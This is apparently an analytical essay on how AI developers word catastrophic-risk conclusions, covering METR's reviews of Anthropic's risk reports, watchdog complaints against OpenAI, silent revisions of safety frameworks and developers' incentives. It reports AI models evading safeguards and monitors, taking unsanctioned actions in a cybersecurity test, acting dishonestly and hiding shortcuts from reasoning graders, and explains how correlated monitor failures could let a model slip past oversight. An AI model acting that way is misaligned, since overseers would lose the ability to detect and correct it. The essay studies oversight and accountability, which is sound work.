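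The most basic problem was that one of the five never said directly whether the model met the threshold. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", but it wrote in the risk report that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined". In the summary of its original review, METR listed this as a significant issue because Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. It would have been accurate to say that 15 people put the chance below 50%, some only after a follow-up, and that one didn't answer.

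One missing answer matters much more in a survey of 16 people than in a survey of a thousand. Even if all 16 had genuinely answered "unlikely", there would have been a lot of doubt about what the rest of the company thought. If those employees had been a random sample of a large workforce, a unanimous result would still have been compatible with about 17% of their colleagues disagreeing. A larger survey would have measured staff opinion more precisely, but without making the opinions themselves more accurate.

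METR also doubted that staff could judge AI's effect on their own work, because people had done this badly in its earlier experiments. In one, experienced programmers thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. The same mistake would lead Anthropic's staff to overrate the model, so not every flaw in the survey made the result too reassuring.

The survey may have been reasonable for its original purpose, since a 50% dividing line suits a yes-or-no decision about whether a model has probably reached a threshold. The mistake was using the same answers to support "very low", a much stronger claim that requires distinguishing 45% from almost zero.

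### From one job to all research

Even if the survey had been perfect and had shown that Opus 4.6 couldn't replace an entry-level researcher, Anthropic would have needed two more steps to conclude that the risk from automated research was very low. METR found significant problems with both steps.

Anthropic assumed that if a model couldn't automate AI research, it couldn't yet automate dangerous research in other fields. METR thought this was probably right, but Anthropic hadn't supported it with an argument, such as a comparison of AI and human experts' performance in several sciences.

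It also assumed that the danger would come only with full automation. METR objected that AI could do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results while people still chose the direction of research. Progress might then speed up enormously without any model completely replacing a researcher.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, largely for reasons that weren't in Anthropic's report. METR had run its own tests of Opus 4.6, and by then the model had been in public use for months without credible reports of it automating any dangerous field. With only the report's evidence, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It would also have asked for much more information and might have called some of the issues critical.

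Anthropic privately gave METR some of the missing evidence, including an analysis of how staff used the model and examples of the mistakes it made. METR found that this made the conclusion more plausible. Anthropic may therefore have had better reasons for its confidence than the ones it published in the risk report. If so, the main fault was in how it explained its reasoning, although METR still needed outside evidence after seeing the private material.

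Anthropic's wording makes it hard to tell how confident the company was. METR understood it to have concluded that the risk was "very low", but Anthropic had also written that the risk was "low for the time being". When the company rated automated research "low" in August, the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* described the rating as unchanged, though a reader who remembered "very low" would have thought the rating had gone up.

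METR published one review of the report as it stood and another that assumed Anthropic would correct it, and recommended the first. The assumed correction removed the significant issue about the missing answer. The review of the uncorrected text is more useful for judging how a company writes without supervision, because a company looks more careful than it was when a reviewer gets problems fixed before publication.

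### The eight claims behind "low"

Anthropic made a far more detailed case in its August 2026 report, organising the argument about misalignment into eight numbered claims. Claims 2 to 6 supply most of the values for the three factors in its formula: probability, expected harm and the share of the harm that safeguards miss.

| Type of misalignment | Does it exist? | Expected harm before safeguards | Would safeguards prevent catastrophe? |
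|---|---|---|---|
| Already known | Yes | Low (Claim 2) | Likely (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, in particular situations | Not rated separately | Low (Claim 4) | Likely (Claim 5) |
| Unknown and widespread | Very unlikely (Claim 3) | Not rated separately | Somewhat likely (Claim 6) |

Claim 7 is that the company has thought of the important ways a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe. Claim 8 is that there is little risk of someone deliberately making a model misaligned.

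Most of these depend on Claim 1, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Anthropic uses "covert capabilities" to mean a model's ability to deliberately undermine the tests and monitoring the company relies on. A model with strong covert capabilities could behave well whenever Anthropic was watching, and the company would then have little reason to trust its other evidence.

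For Claim 3, Anthropic gives four reasons for thinking that widespread unknown misalignment is very unlikely. Earlier models with similar training didn't show it, and the current models' training seems unlikely to have produced it. When researchers deliberately trained models to be misaligned, the bad behaviour was easy to notice. The alignment assessment of the new models didn't find it either. These reasons are less independent than they seem, because a model that was good enough at hiding its goals could undermine all of them except perhaps the second.

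Safeguards also depend on Claim 1, so two of the factors in the calculation can be wrong together. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has strong covert abilities. If it doesn't have them, there is a 5% chance that it is misaligned and safeguards miss 10% of the harm, so on average 0.5% of the harm it could do gets through. If it does have them, the company can't trust its test results, so the chance of misalignment goes back up to 20%. Safeguards then miss 80% of the harm, so on average 16% gets through.

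The overall figure is then 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 16%, or about 2%. Averaging each factor separately and multiplying the two averages would give about 1.1%, roughly half the right answer. These figures are invented. The three-factor formula can give the right answer, but only if each factor takes account of the others, which is very hard to do with words such as "unlikely".

Claim 5 has a similar weakness. For reversible harm, Anthropic argues that a misaligned model would probably have to try many times, often where the company was monitoring, so monitors would notice at least one attempt and staff could then prevent the harm. If monitors have a 20% chance of noticing each attempt and the model tries 20 times, they have about a 99% chance of noticing at least one.

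But that result assumes the monitors fail independently. If the model's claim that everything is a simulation causes them to miss one attempt, it will probably cause them to miss the next 19. A month later, Anthropic found that one set of its monitors would have failed in roughly this way during the Mythos 5 incident, although others would have caught it.

Anthropic knew about much of this. It listed several limitations of its argument, including stronger covert abilities, sudden changes in larger models, greater awareness of tests, and narrow kinds of misalignment that might be harder to find and more harmful than it expected. It also had Claude review the assessment. Mowshowitz complained that the company concedes objections like these without changing its conclusions. That can be reasonable, since an author can take an objection into account before choosing a rating. But Anthropic didn't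 show how much any of the limitations had affected the result, so readers can't tell whether it took them into account.

Mowshowitz also pointed out how much Anthropic had exposed its models' written reasoning to grading pressure. This matters for Claim 1 because a model that learns to write reasoning that pleases a grader may become harder to monitor. Google's accident with Gemini had roughly that effect, since the model mentioned fewer of its shortcuts.

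### Why the parts don't add up to "very low"

As Mowshowitz objected, the total risk can't be "very low" if it includes the "low" risk from engineered misalignment in Claim 8. Anthropic applies that rating to the risk itself, and no later factor reduces it. The objection doesn't apply to Claims 2 and 4, which also use the word "low", because there Anthropic rates the expected harm before safeguards. It could argue that safeguards would prevent most of that harm and reduce the risk to "very low".

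Anthropic could answer that the word has a looser meaning in Claim 8 or that the overall rating excludes engineered misalignment. Either answer would make the reasoning consistent, but readers would need to know which one Anthropic intended. If Anthropic had used rough numbers, someone would probably have noticed the problem while adding them up.

Even without Claim 8, several very low risks can add up to a low one. Suppose "very low" means anything below 1 in 1,000. Three risks of 1 in 1,500 would each qualify, but together they come to 1 in 500. A company that rates individual risks in words therefore has to decide how big each one is, even if it never publishes the figures.

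### Agreement as a best guess

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the August argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

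These criticisms are compatible with the conclusion. A report can fail to rule out misalignment even though the risk of catastrophe is low, because a misaligned model might not be capable enough to cause one. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed with Anthropic mainly because of the models' limited abilities, and much less because of the company's safeguards or alignment training.

Their reasoning is less reassuring about future models than Anthropic's. Safeguards and alignment training might improve along with the models, but developers build new models to be more capable. If the risk is low mainly because the current model's abilities are limited, the same conclusion could become false within a few releases, even if the company's training and monitoring stay as good as they are now.

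Jurkovic and colleagues also became more doubtful about Anthropic's monitoring after reading examples the company had left out of the public version. In the May review, however, private information had made METR more confident in the company's conclusion. Outsiders therefore can't assume that unpublished evidence is more or less favorable to the company than the published evidence.

Jurkovic and colleagues described their October review as relatively lightweight, and they didn't investigate the models or interview staff for it. That makes their agreement weaker evidence, but it affects their criticism less, because reviewers can show that an argument has a gap just by reading it but need other evidence to show that its conclusion is true.

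### A warning threshold that Anthropic may have missed

By August, Anthropic had changed its threshold for automated research. The February report was about whether a model could fully automate the work, while the new threshold depended on whether AI was helping to double the pace of progress. This addressed METR's objection that progress could speed up dangerously while people were still involved, whether or not the objection prompted the change.

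Anthropic acknowledged in August that AI had made its research much faster, but didn't think the pace had doubled. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), it also said that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code for its main systems. That share alone doesn't establish how much faster the research has become, because limited computing power or the time people take to decide what to try next can still slow it down.

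In November, after examining Anthropic's data much more closely, METR concluded that the August report had understated the acceleration. It thought the company had plausibly crossed what it called an early-warning threshold by July 15, the last day the report covered. In an assessment published the same day as this conclusion, METR estimated that by October Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. AI's help with the research probably caused most of the increase.

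METR said only that the company had plausibly crossed the threshold in July, not that it probably had. The October estimate doesn't prove that it had, since the pace could have increased over the summer. METR still agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. An early-warning threshold is supposed to come before serious danger, so a company can cross it while its current models remain fairly safe.

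Still, this is the clearest case in which a weakness that METR had identified might have changed an answer. In May, METR had warned that Anthropic's argument could miss a large acceleration in research, though the company's conclusion about Opus 4.6 still held. A few months and several models later, whether research had accelerated was a close question. A method that is accurate only when the answer is obvious is most likely to fail in close cases like this one, where a developer most needs it.

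### Right conclusion, weak argument

A developer can be overconfident even when its conclusion turns out to be true. The fair test is whether the evidence it had when it published the conclusion justified its confidence.

Suppose a reader started out 80% sure that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. Say the survey's result had a 95% chance of occurring if the risk was very low, and still a 70% chance if it was considerably higher, because staff could tick the same box in either case. The result should then make the reader only about 84% sure. Next, the reader learns that the model has been in public use for months without anyone reporting that it has automated a dangerous field. If the chance of no such report was 95% with a very low risk and 20% with a higher one, the reader should now be about 96% sure.

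With these invented figures, a developer that claimed in February to be 96% sure because of the survey would have been overconfident. By May, evidence that didn't exist in February would have justified the same claim. METR's agreement in May therefore doesn't show that Anthropic's confidence was justified in February.

METR's verdicts are easy to misread. Mowshowitz headed a section of a post about the October review "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low". That is accurate, but customers and officials in a hurry may remember only the second half, and Anthropic could truthfully tell them that independent reviewers had agreed with it five times. The reviewers' doubts were mostly about whether the next conclusion would be reliable, and their agreement about the current model doesn't resolve those doubts.

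Most of the flaws that METR found in the February survey made the risk look smaller. Anthropic's incentive to reassure people could explain this pattern, but METR's task makes the evidence for that weaker. METR was checking an argument that the risk was very low, so it naturally spent most of its time looking for reasons the risk might be higher. If Anthropic had argued that its model was extremely dangerous, reviewers would probably have found more mistakes in the other direction.

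Vague conclusions also make agreement easier. Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. Cotra, giving a personal view rather than METR's, wants evaluators to publish much more of the underlying evidence so that other scientists can judge both the companies and the evaluators. If Anthropic had written in February that the risk was below 1 in 10,000, METR would have had to decide whether it agreed with that figure. Because Anthropic wrote "very low" instead, METR could agree without either organisation finding out whether they meant the same thing.

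METR had already suggested a partial remedy in its 2025 review, when it asked Anthropic to identify the critical evidence, meaning evidence that would change the conclusion if it turned out to be wrong. Under that standard, Anthropic would have had to say in the February report whether the survey was critical. If it was, the missing answer and the 50% option should have lowered the company's confidence, and if it wasn't, Anthropic should have told readers what its confidence depended on.

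## What do watchdogs object to, and how do developers answer?

METR had Anthropic's cooperation for its reviews, but most other watchdogs work from public documents. Their main complaints are that developers leave out conclusions they promised, make vague commitments, loosen those commitments without saying so, and publish claims that outsiders can't check.

### Conclusions that never appeared

In September 2026, the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53 at least three times that year. The law requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks. OpenAI had published one in May, but Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, found that the company hadn't applied the framework's ratings to any of its major models since then, including GPT-6 Astra.

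OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers four categories of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. For every category except manipulation, the company describes three tiers of increasingly dangerous ability.

OpenAI told Forlini it was "confident" that it complied with the law. The company had rated the models under an older policy, the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) calls "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), for example, treats those models as High for cybersecurity and biological and chemical risk, but below High for AI self-improvement. The Midas Project objects that the older policy includes no assessment of loss of control.

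OpenAI promised less than the accusation suggests. The new framework says OpenAI uses tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and doesn't commit it to publishing a tier for each model. It also calls the loss-of-control tiers exploratory, except for self-improvement, which OpenAI did rate. The missing cyber tier hardly matters for Astra, because OpenAI rated the model "critical" on the older scale, which describes much the same ability as the top tier.

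The charge is stronger on loss of control itself. OpenAI says in the framework that it currently estimates the probability and severity of harm from loss of control, and that it publishes details of its assessments "in system cards or in other reporting" when a model launches. A reader would therefore expect at least a paragraph on the subject.

OpenAI did publish relevant evidence. In Astra's system card, it admits that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and says it has added monitoring for misalignment whenever Astra uses tools for outside customers. But it leaves readers to infer the overall risk. A model reaches the second loss-of-control tier if, among other things, it can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its reasoning. To assign a tier, OpenAI would have had to say how close Astra was to that description.

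Two weeks after the accusation, OpenAI scrapped the release of a newer Astra model. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization" (Parks, 2026, *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*). So OpenAI does assess something close to loss of control and is willing to cancel a release over the result. This makes it less likely that the company left out the rating because it had done no assessment, but readers still don't know what the threshold is.

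### Commitments too vague to break

The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking a fairly specific promise because OpenAI had made one. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, told Forlini that under SB 53 it is "totally up to" developers "to choose what the rules are". A developer that wants to avoid such accusations can therefore choose vaguer rules.

An earlier dispute shows how this protects a company. In February 2026, the Midas Project said that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI rated as high risk for cybersecurity, without the safeguards against misalignment that its policy required. OpenAI replied that the watchdog had misread the policy, but conceded to Fortune (2026) that the wording was "ambiguous". The safety report released with the model said the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, which OpenAI believed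 this one couldn't. OpenAI may always have meant this, but it wrote the rule, interpreted it and judged whether its own model met the condition.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much companies commit to in their safety frameworks. They wrote the study at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, and scored twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They published each company's score on every criterion, with quotations and reasons. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%.

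Some criteria assess things other than wording, such as whether a company has an executive in charge of risk, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean vague language. But Stelling and colleagues did find plenty of vagueness. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Most also used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" when describing major decisions such as pausing development.

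Developers can reply that the science is too young for precise promises, and Stelling and colleagues accept that this may partly explain the low scores. They calculated that a company that copied the best of the twelve companies' practices on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. It would score only 39% for analysing risk, where the science is hardest, but 75% for governance, where the median is 20%. The excuse is weakest for governance, because a company needs no new science to say who can stop a release.

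The study's main limitation is that documents may not reflect what companies do. A company may take more precautions than it promises, especially if its lawyers worry that California will enforce every promise, or it may take fewer, and the study couldn't detect either. Stelling and colleagues also scored whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, covers companies' conduct as well as their documents in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). For the summer edition, the institute gathered evidence on nine companies up to June 3 and organised it under 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts graded the areas they knew about, weighing the indicators as they liked, and the institute averaged their grades.

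| Company | Overall grade | Score out of 4.3 | Answered the institute's survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | No |

The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. The index gives credit for answering, though careful companies may also be more willing to answer. The institute admits that it can't easily tell poor transparency from poor safety, and it has to assume that companies' official reports are true. A developer can therefore improve its grade by writing more, whether or not its models become safer.

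Reviewers, much like Stelling and colleagues, complained that thresholds were rarely quantitative. The two findings aren't fully independent, because the institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence to assess safety frameworks, although the institute's own panel did the grading.

Mistral objected that the approach penalises companies that let anyone download and modify their models. It told Axios, for *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, that its customers can build in whatever safety controls they need. The objection is reasonable for some indicators, such as the one on stopping customers from removing safeguards. But the objection doesn't explain why Mistral has no published safety framework, since a company can release a model's weights and still write one.

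### Changes that nobody announced

The index's reviewers also accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta of weakening or abandoning prominent promises to pause if their models became too dangerous. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) looked for smaller changes by comparing successive versions of developers' frameworks line by line and checking the differences against what the developers said they had changed.

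Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions by seven companies. A commitment was any statement in which a company bound itself to a practice, however weakly. Zhu ranked the verbs from strongest to weakest: "must" and "will", then "intend to" and "aim to", then "may" and "consider", and finally "recommend". A move from "will" to "may" counted as a material change, as did a change to what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who carries it out, what the company discloses, or what happens as a result. Most material changes involved something other than the verb.

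For eight of the revisions, the company had published some account of what was new. Those eight contained 392 material changes.

| What the company's account told readers | Changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| What changed, and in which direction | 140 | OpenAI may relax safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them |
| Only the general area of the change | 134 | A changelog entry that procedural commitments had changed |
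| Nothing | 118 | OpenAI will not ordinarily require extra safety measures for certain models derived from less capable ones |

Companies failed to announce 64% of the changes if partly announced changes count as unannounced, and 30% if they count as announced. The 30% figure is more reliable because most disagreements between coders were about whether a company had fully or only partly announced a change, which affects only the 64% figure.

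Zhu made the final coding decisions, but every other coder was a version of Claude, which is made by Anthropic, one of the companies in the study. Two Claude models that checked a sample for Zhu agreed closely with the final codes on whether a change was material, with Krippendorff's alphas of 0.94 and 1.00 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). They agreed less on how fully the company had announced a change, scoring 0.59 and 0.60 on the relevant cases, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. Their codes would have lowered the strict rate in that sample from 58% to between 52% and 55%, so the disagreements didn't change the overall finding. The results also show no obvious favouritism toward Anthropic, whose two revisions had strict rates of 56% and 67%.

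Zhu also found that 75% of the material changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. That figure leaves out 173 new commitments. When they are included, the share falls to just under half of all changes, so the 75% figure does not show that the frameworks as a whole became three-quarters weaker. New commitments may be less demanding than the ones they replace, though.

The most important finding for incentives is that, by the strict measure, companies failed to announce 70% of weakenings but only 52% of strengthenings. Weakenings went unannounced more often in seven of the eight revisions. If companies were equally likely to announce both kinds of change, a split at least that lopsided would occur about 7% of the time, so the evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. Zhu doesn't infer that companies meant to hide anything, because people who write changelogs may be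 more enthusiastic about what they have added.

In partial defence of developers, they often announce their biggest changes. Anthropic explained at length why it was dropping its promise to pause unilaterally, and Zhu's count gives that change no more weight than a minor one. But some unannounced changes were important. Google DeepMind once defined a threshold for automated research as progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". It later replaced the figures with "historical rates" and, in announcing the revision, said it had "sharpened" its capability levels. METR has argued that Anthropic crossed its own threshold for doubling the pace of progress. Outsiders would find it much harder to make that argument about Google DeepMind's threshold without a number.

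Zhu proposes that developers list every material change and its direction. A marked-up copy of the old text would also work. Anthropic published a marked-up copy for five of its seven revisions, but not for the largest, in February 2026. That revision made 86 material changes, and Anthropic didn't mention 27 of them at all. SB 53 requires companies to justify material changes, but a general explanation can satisfy the requirement. Zhu found no drop in silent changes after the law took effect, though eight revisions are too few to judge the law's impact.

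### Claims that outsiders can't check

On September 9, 2026, US Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI about reports that it had restricted independent auditing of incidents in which its models evaded safeguards. He also complained that GPT-6 Astra was "even less auditable and more prone to deception". OpenAI had conceded part of the point about auditability when it admitted that Astra was harder to monitor. But it reports that Astra is "significantly less likely" than GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions in realistic tests. Blumenthal and OpenAI could both be right, since a model can behave better on average while its remaining bad behaviour becomes harder to catch, but outsiders can't tell without access to the tests.

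Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a way to handle such claims in papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Authors would list every safety claim, the exact model version tested, the test conditions and the main uncertainties. They would also choose one of three levels of disclosure. At the first, they publish enough for anyone to repeat the work. At the second, they show sensitive material to a confidential panel, which publishes a statement on whether the evidence is adequate. At the third, they show the sensitive material to nobody, but may not use it to claim that a model is below a danger threshold or fit for release.

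This would limit how confident a developer could sound when it withholds its evidence. A developer could still keep a weapons test secret, but it would have to write "we saw no sign of this in our tests" instead of "the risk is low". At present, a company can publish a firm conclusion without publishing the evidence for it.

The usual objection is that publishing dangerous tests would help attackers. The confidential panel mostly addresses this, and METR has already reviewed private evidence from Anthropic in a similar way. Finding enough independent reviewers is harder. Vishwarupe and colleagues would exclude anyone who had worked with the company in the previous five years, and would begin with at most five papers a year.

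A bigger weakness is that the rules would apply only to conference papers. Developers publish their most important safety conclusions in system cards and risk reports, which don't have to be accepted by a journal or conference. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies want the prestige of peer review. Companies do want it for their research, but one that found the rules inconvenient could publish its findings on its own website. The proposal would work better if a regulator or a large customer required it.

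### "Not a safe AI company"

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement calling the company "not a safe AI company". The statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, according to The Next Web's article *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. The organisers also cited the company's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. They counted more than 1,000 signatures by November 24.

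The facts behind the second complaint are not in doubt, since Anthropic announced the change itself. Whether the change made the company less safe depends on whether Anthropic is right that pausing alone would let less careful rivals set the pace. Someone who accepts that argument could think the old promise was a mistake, while someone who rejects it will think the company removed a limit just as it was about to matter.

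The statement is no more precise as a safety conclusion than "very low". It sets no standard for a safe AI company, and its signatories probably don't share one, because they ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster. The vague wording made it easier for all of them to sign, though some may have meant that Anthropic is reckless and others only that it is no better than its competitors.

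### What the watchdogs stand to gain

Watchdogs also have incentives, mostly to raise alarm. A nonprofit that found nothing wrong would get little press coverage and might struggle to persuade donors that its work was urgent. Releasing the November statement on the eve of a record share sale was also good for publicity, though investors had an obvious reason to want the information then.

Some watchdogs also want particular policies. Axios notes that the Future of Life Institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of its graders share its concerns. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, signed the November statement four months after the index ranked Anthropic first. His signature is consistent with that ranking, because the best of nine companies can still be unsafe. But the institute also organised a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence,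 and one of the index's 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed it, so a company that sincerely disagrees with that policy loses credit for saying so.

One grader, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, which has also been in a dispute with OpenAI, a company she may have graded. Encode campaigns for AI regulation and supported some of Elon Musk's arguments in his lawsuit against OpenAI. OpenAI then subpoenaed Encode's lawyer, Nathan Calvin, demanding, among other things, his private communications about SB 53. Fortune (2025) reported Calvin's view that OpenAI was using the lawsuit to intimidate its critics and imply that Musk was behind them. The institute says it chose graders without conflicts of interest. OpenAI came second, so there is no sign that the dispute hurt its grade, but the institute keeps individual grades confidential.

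Academics have a milder incentive to report striking results, which can tempt them to stop checking once they have a publishable one. In Zhu's early coding, itemised changelogs seemed to leave fewer changes unannounced than narrative ones, and the difference just passed a common test of statistical significance. After rechecking the disputed cases, Zhu reported that the difference was no longer established.

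A watchdog's motives matter less when readers can check its evidence. Anyone can look for a loss-of-control rating in Astra's system card, and Zhu released the coding of every commitment. But outsiders can't find out how each of the institute's seven experts reached a grade, so they have to take the C+ partly on trust, as they do with a developer's rating of "low".

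## Can the effect of incentives be told apart from honest uncertainty?

A developer may write a hedge such as "but not negligible" out of honest doubt or to protect itself, and readers can't tell which from the sentence alone. They need cases in which the two would lead to different wording.

Incentives can also change what people believe. Someone whose salary, shares and friendships depend on a company may find a weak argument for safety convincing and truthfully report that belief, while an author with less at stake might have written something else. Comparing private and public statements can catch lies, but it can miss this effect because the statements would match.

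Five comparisons could help.

| Comparison | Data needed | Sign of a reassuring slant |
|---|---|---|
| Authors with different stakes | Separate conclusions from the same evidence | The author with more to lose is calmer |
| Private and public versions | Early drafts and individual estimates | The public version is calmer or vaguer |
| Dates of share sales, releases and lawsuits | Many dated conclusions, and a record of how the evidence changed | The wording changes when the evidence hasn't |
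| Good and bad news | The strength of each finding, and how far it moved the estimate | Bad news counts for less |
| Headline and body | The full text | The headline is surer than the argument |

### The same evidence, different authors

Ideally, an insider and an outsider would each write a conclusion from the same evidence without seeing the other's. No AI developer appears to have tried this.

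METR's reviews come closest to separating the two. Jurkovic and colleagues based their October review entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the August risk report. They agreed with the company that the risk from misalignment was low, but thought much less of its argument. On automated research, METR also accepted the "low" rating but thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed its early-warning threshold. Any effect of incentives on the company's judgement would probably be greater for a threshold than for a rating, because crossing a threshold can bring extra obligations. But METR had far more data by November than the August report contained, which could explain the disagreement even if incentives had no effect.

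The reviewers' agreement with Anthropic's rating of "low" is weaker evidence than it looks, because they had read that rating before they chose their own, and people tend to stay close to an answer they have already seen. Anthropic could also have vetoed the October review, although Jurkovic and colleagues report that the company removed nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions while it checked the text.

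METR's stakes may not be different enough either. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. If Gyges is right, METR's agreement with a developer is weak evidence that a reviewer without those ties would also have agreed. METR's criticisms become more persuasive, however, because friendship would tend to soften them.

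The UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic both wrote about Mythos 5's behaviour in the institute's cybersecurity test. According to Anthropic, the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. Anthropic had more to lose than the institute and still used very harsh words. But the institute's account came out alongside Anthropic's, so the case is weak evidence of how Anthropic writes when nobody is checking.

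The 20 evaluation reports that Staufer and colleagues scored from 0 to 2 allow a rougher comparison. For discussing limitations, the seven reports by outside evaluators averaged 1.71 and the 13 by developers averaged 1.08. The reports covered different models and had different purposes, so this doesn't show that the developers were hiding anything. None of the seven outside evaluators explained how they had been chosen or paid, which makes it hard to say how much their incentives differed from the developers'.

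### Private and public versions

METR has seen the private versions of several Anthropic reports. For the pilot report, Anthropic (2025) showed METR, its own Stress-Testing team and other technical staff the text it had removed, and asked METR and the Stress-Testing team whether the removals were appropriate. METR (2026) also read the unredacted sabotage report on Opus 4.6 and reviewed two successive versions of it.

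Private evidence made METR more worried in the October review but not in the May one. If Anthropic mainly withheld bad news, that evidence should have made METR more worried both times.

Even an unredacted report is written by the company for readers, so it would be more useful to know what individual researchers thought before anyone had proposed an official rating. A developer could ask each contributor for a probability before drafting began and give the answers to an outsider, who would publish the median and range alongside the finished report. The lack of consensus that kept Anthropic from giving a figure in the pilot report would not prevent this, because readers also want to know how much the contributors disagree.

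The February survey of 16 employees is the closest thing to such a record. Anthropic's public summary was firmer and more reassuring than the private answers, and METR criticised it for counting a missing answer as a negative one. Carelessness is a plausible explanation, but the difference is still the clearest sign of slant from this kind of comparison.

### The months before Anthropic sold shares

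Anthropic raised its misalignment rating about three months before its public offering, when a company that cared only about its share price would have wanted to sound reassuring. It also published, or allowed others to publish, much other bad news before trading began on November 19, 2026.

| Date | What appeared | Days before trading |
|---|---|---|
| August 14 | Anthropic raised its rating from "very low" to "low" | 97 |
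| September 9 | Anthropic disclosed a fourth break-in and criticised its models' reasoning | 71 |
| October 20 | METR published a critical review that Anthropic could have vetoed | 30 |
| October 23 | Anthropic accused Mythos 5 of severe dishonesty | 27 |
| November 10 | Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research | 9 |

The September disclosure is especially hard to explain as salesmanship. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts but missed some that turned out to involve internet access. It noticed them in August while gathering material for METR, and they contained the fourth incident. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged, and found nothing else as severe. A company that wanted to avoid bad news before a share sale would be unlikely to search 3,400 times as many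 records for it. But METR was about to read some of the transcripts, so it was also prudent for Anthropic to find any problems first.

The August rating is weaker evidence than its date suggests. The first cybersecurity incidents were already public, and the UK institute had published its first report on Mythos 5 ten days earlier, so a rating of "very low" would have looked odd. The company also couldn't have delayed the rating until after the sale without breaking its own schedule for risk reports.

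Securities law makes the dates even harder to interpret. A coming share sale gives a company a reason to sound calm, but section 11 also greatly increases what it could owe investors for concealing bad news. Both an honest company and a dishonest one with good legal advice would therefore disclose bad news before an offering.

Admitting damaging facts can also improve a company's reputation. Mowshowitz was at first sceptical of Anthropic's risk reports, but the August one somewhat improved his opinion of the company, provided it wasn't "silently omitting the worst of it". If customers, recruits and officials reacted the same way, publishing the bad news may have benefited Anthropic more than withholding it.

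This reply refutes the claim that Anthropic must have been acting against its own interests, but it doesn't show that the disclosures were misleading. A garage that wants repeat business may tell drivers that their brakes don't need replacing, and the brakes may still be fine. For a reader who wants to know how dangerous a model is, an incentive to be accurate is as good as a commitment to accuracy while the incentive lasts.

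But readers can recognise an admission about a break-in much more easily than they can tell whether a rating of "low" should have been "medium". A developer could therefore earn trust through its admissions and rely on that trust when it chooses a rating.

A proper study of timing would need dozens of ratings by several developers, some written near a sale, release or lawsuit and others in quiet periods. System cards aren't much help because they normally come out with a release. Reports on models that a company has decided not to sell would make a better comparison. Anthropic had such a report in August, when, according to Axios, it had no plan to release Model 2. But the report gave a single misalignment rating covering both Model 2 and Mythos 5, so readers can't tell whether Anthropic was franker about the unreleased model.

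### Does bad news count as much as good?

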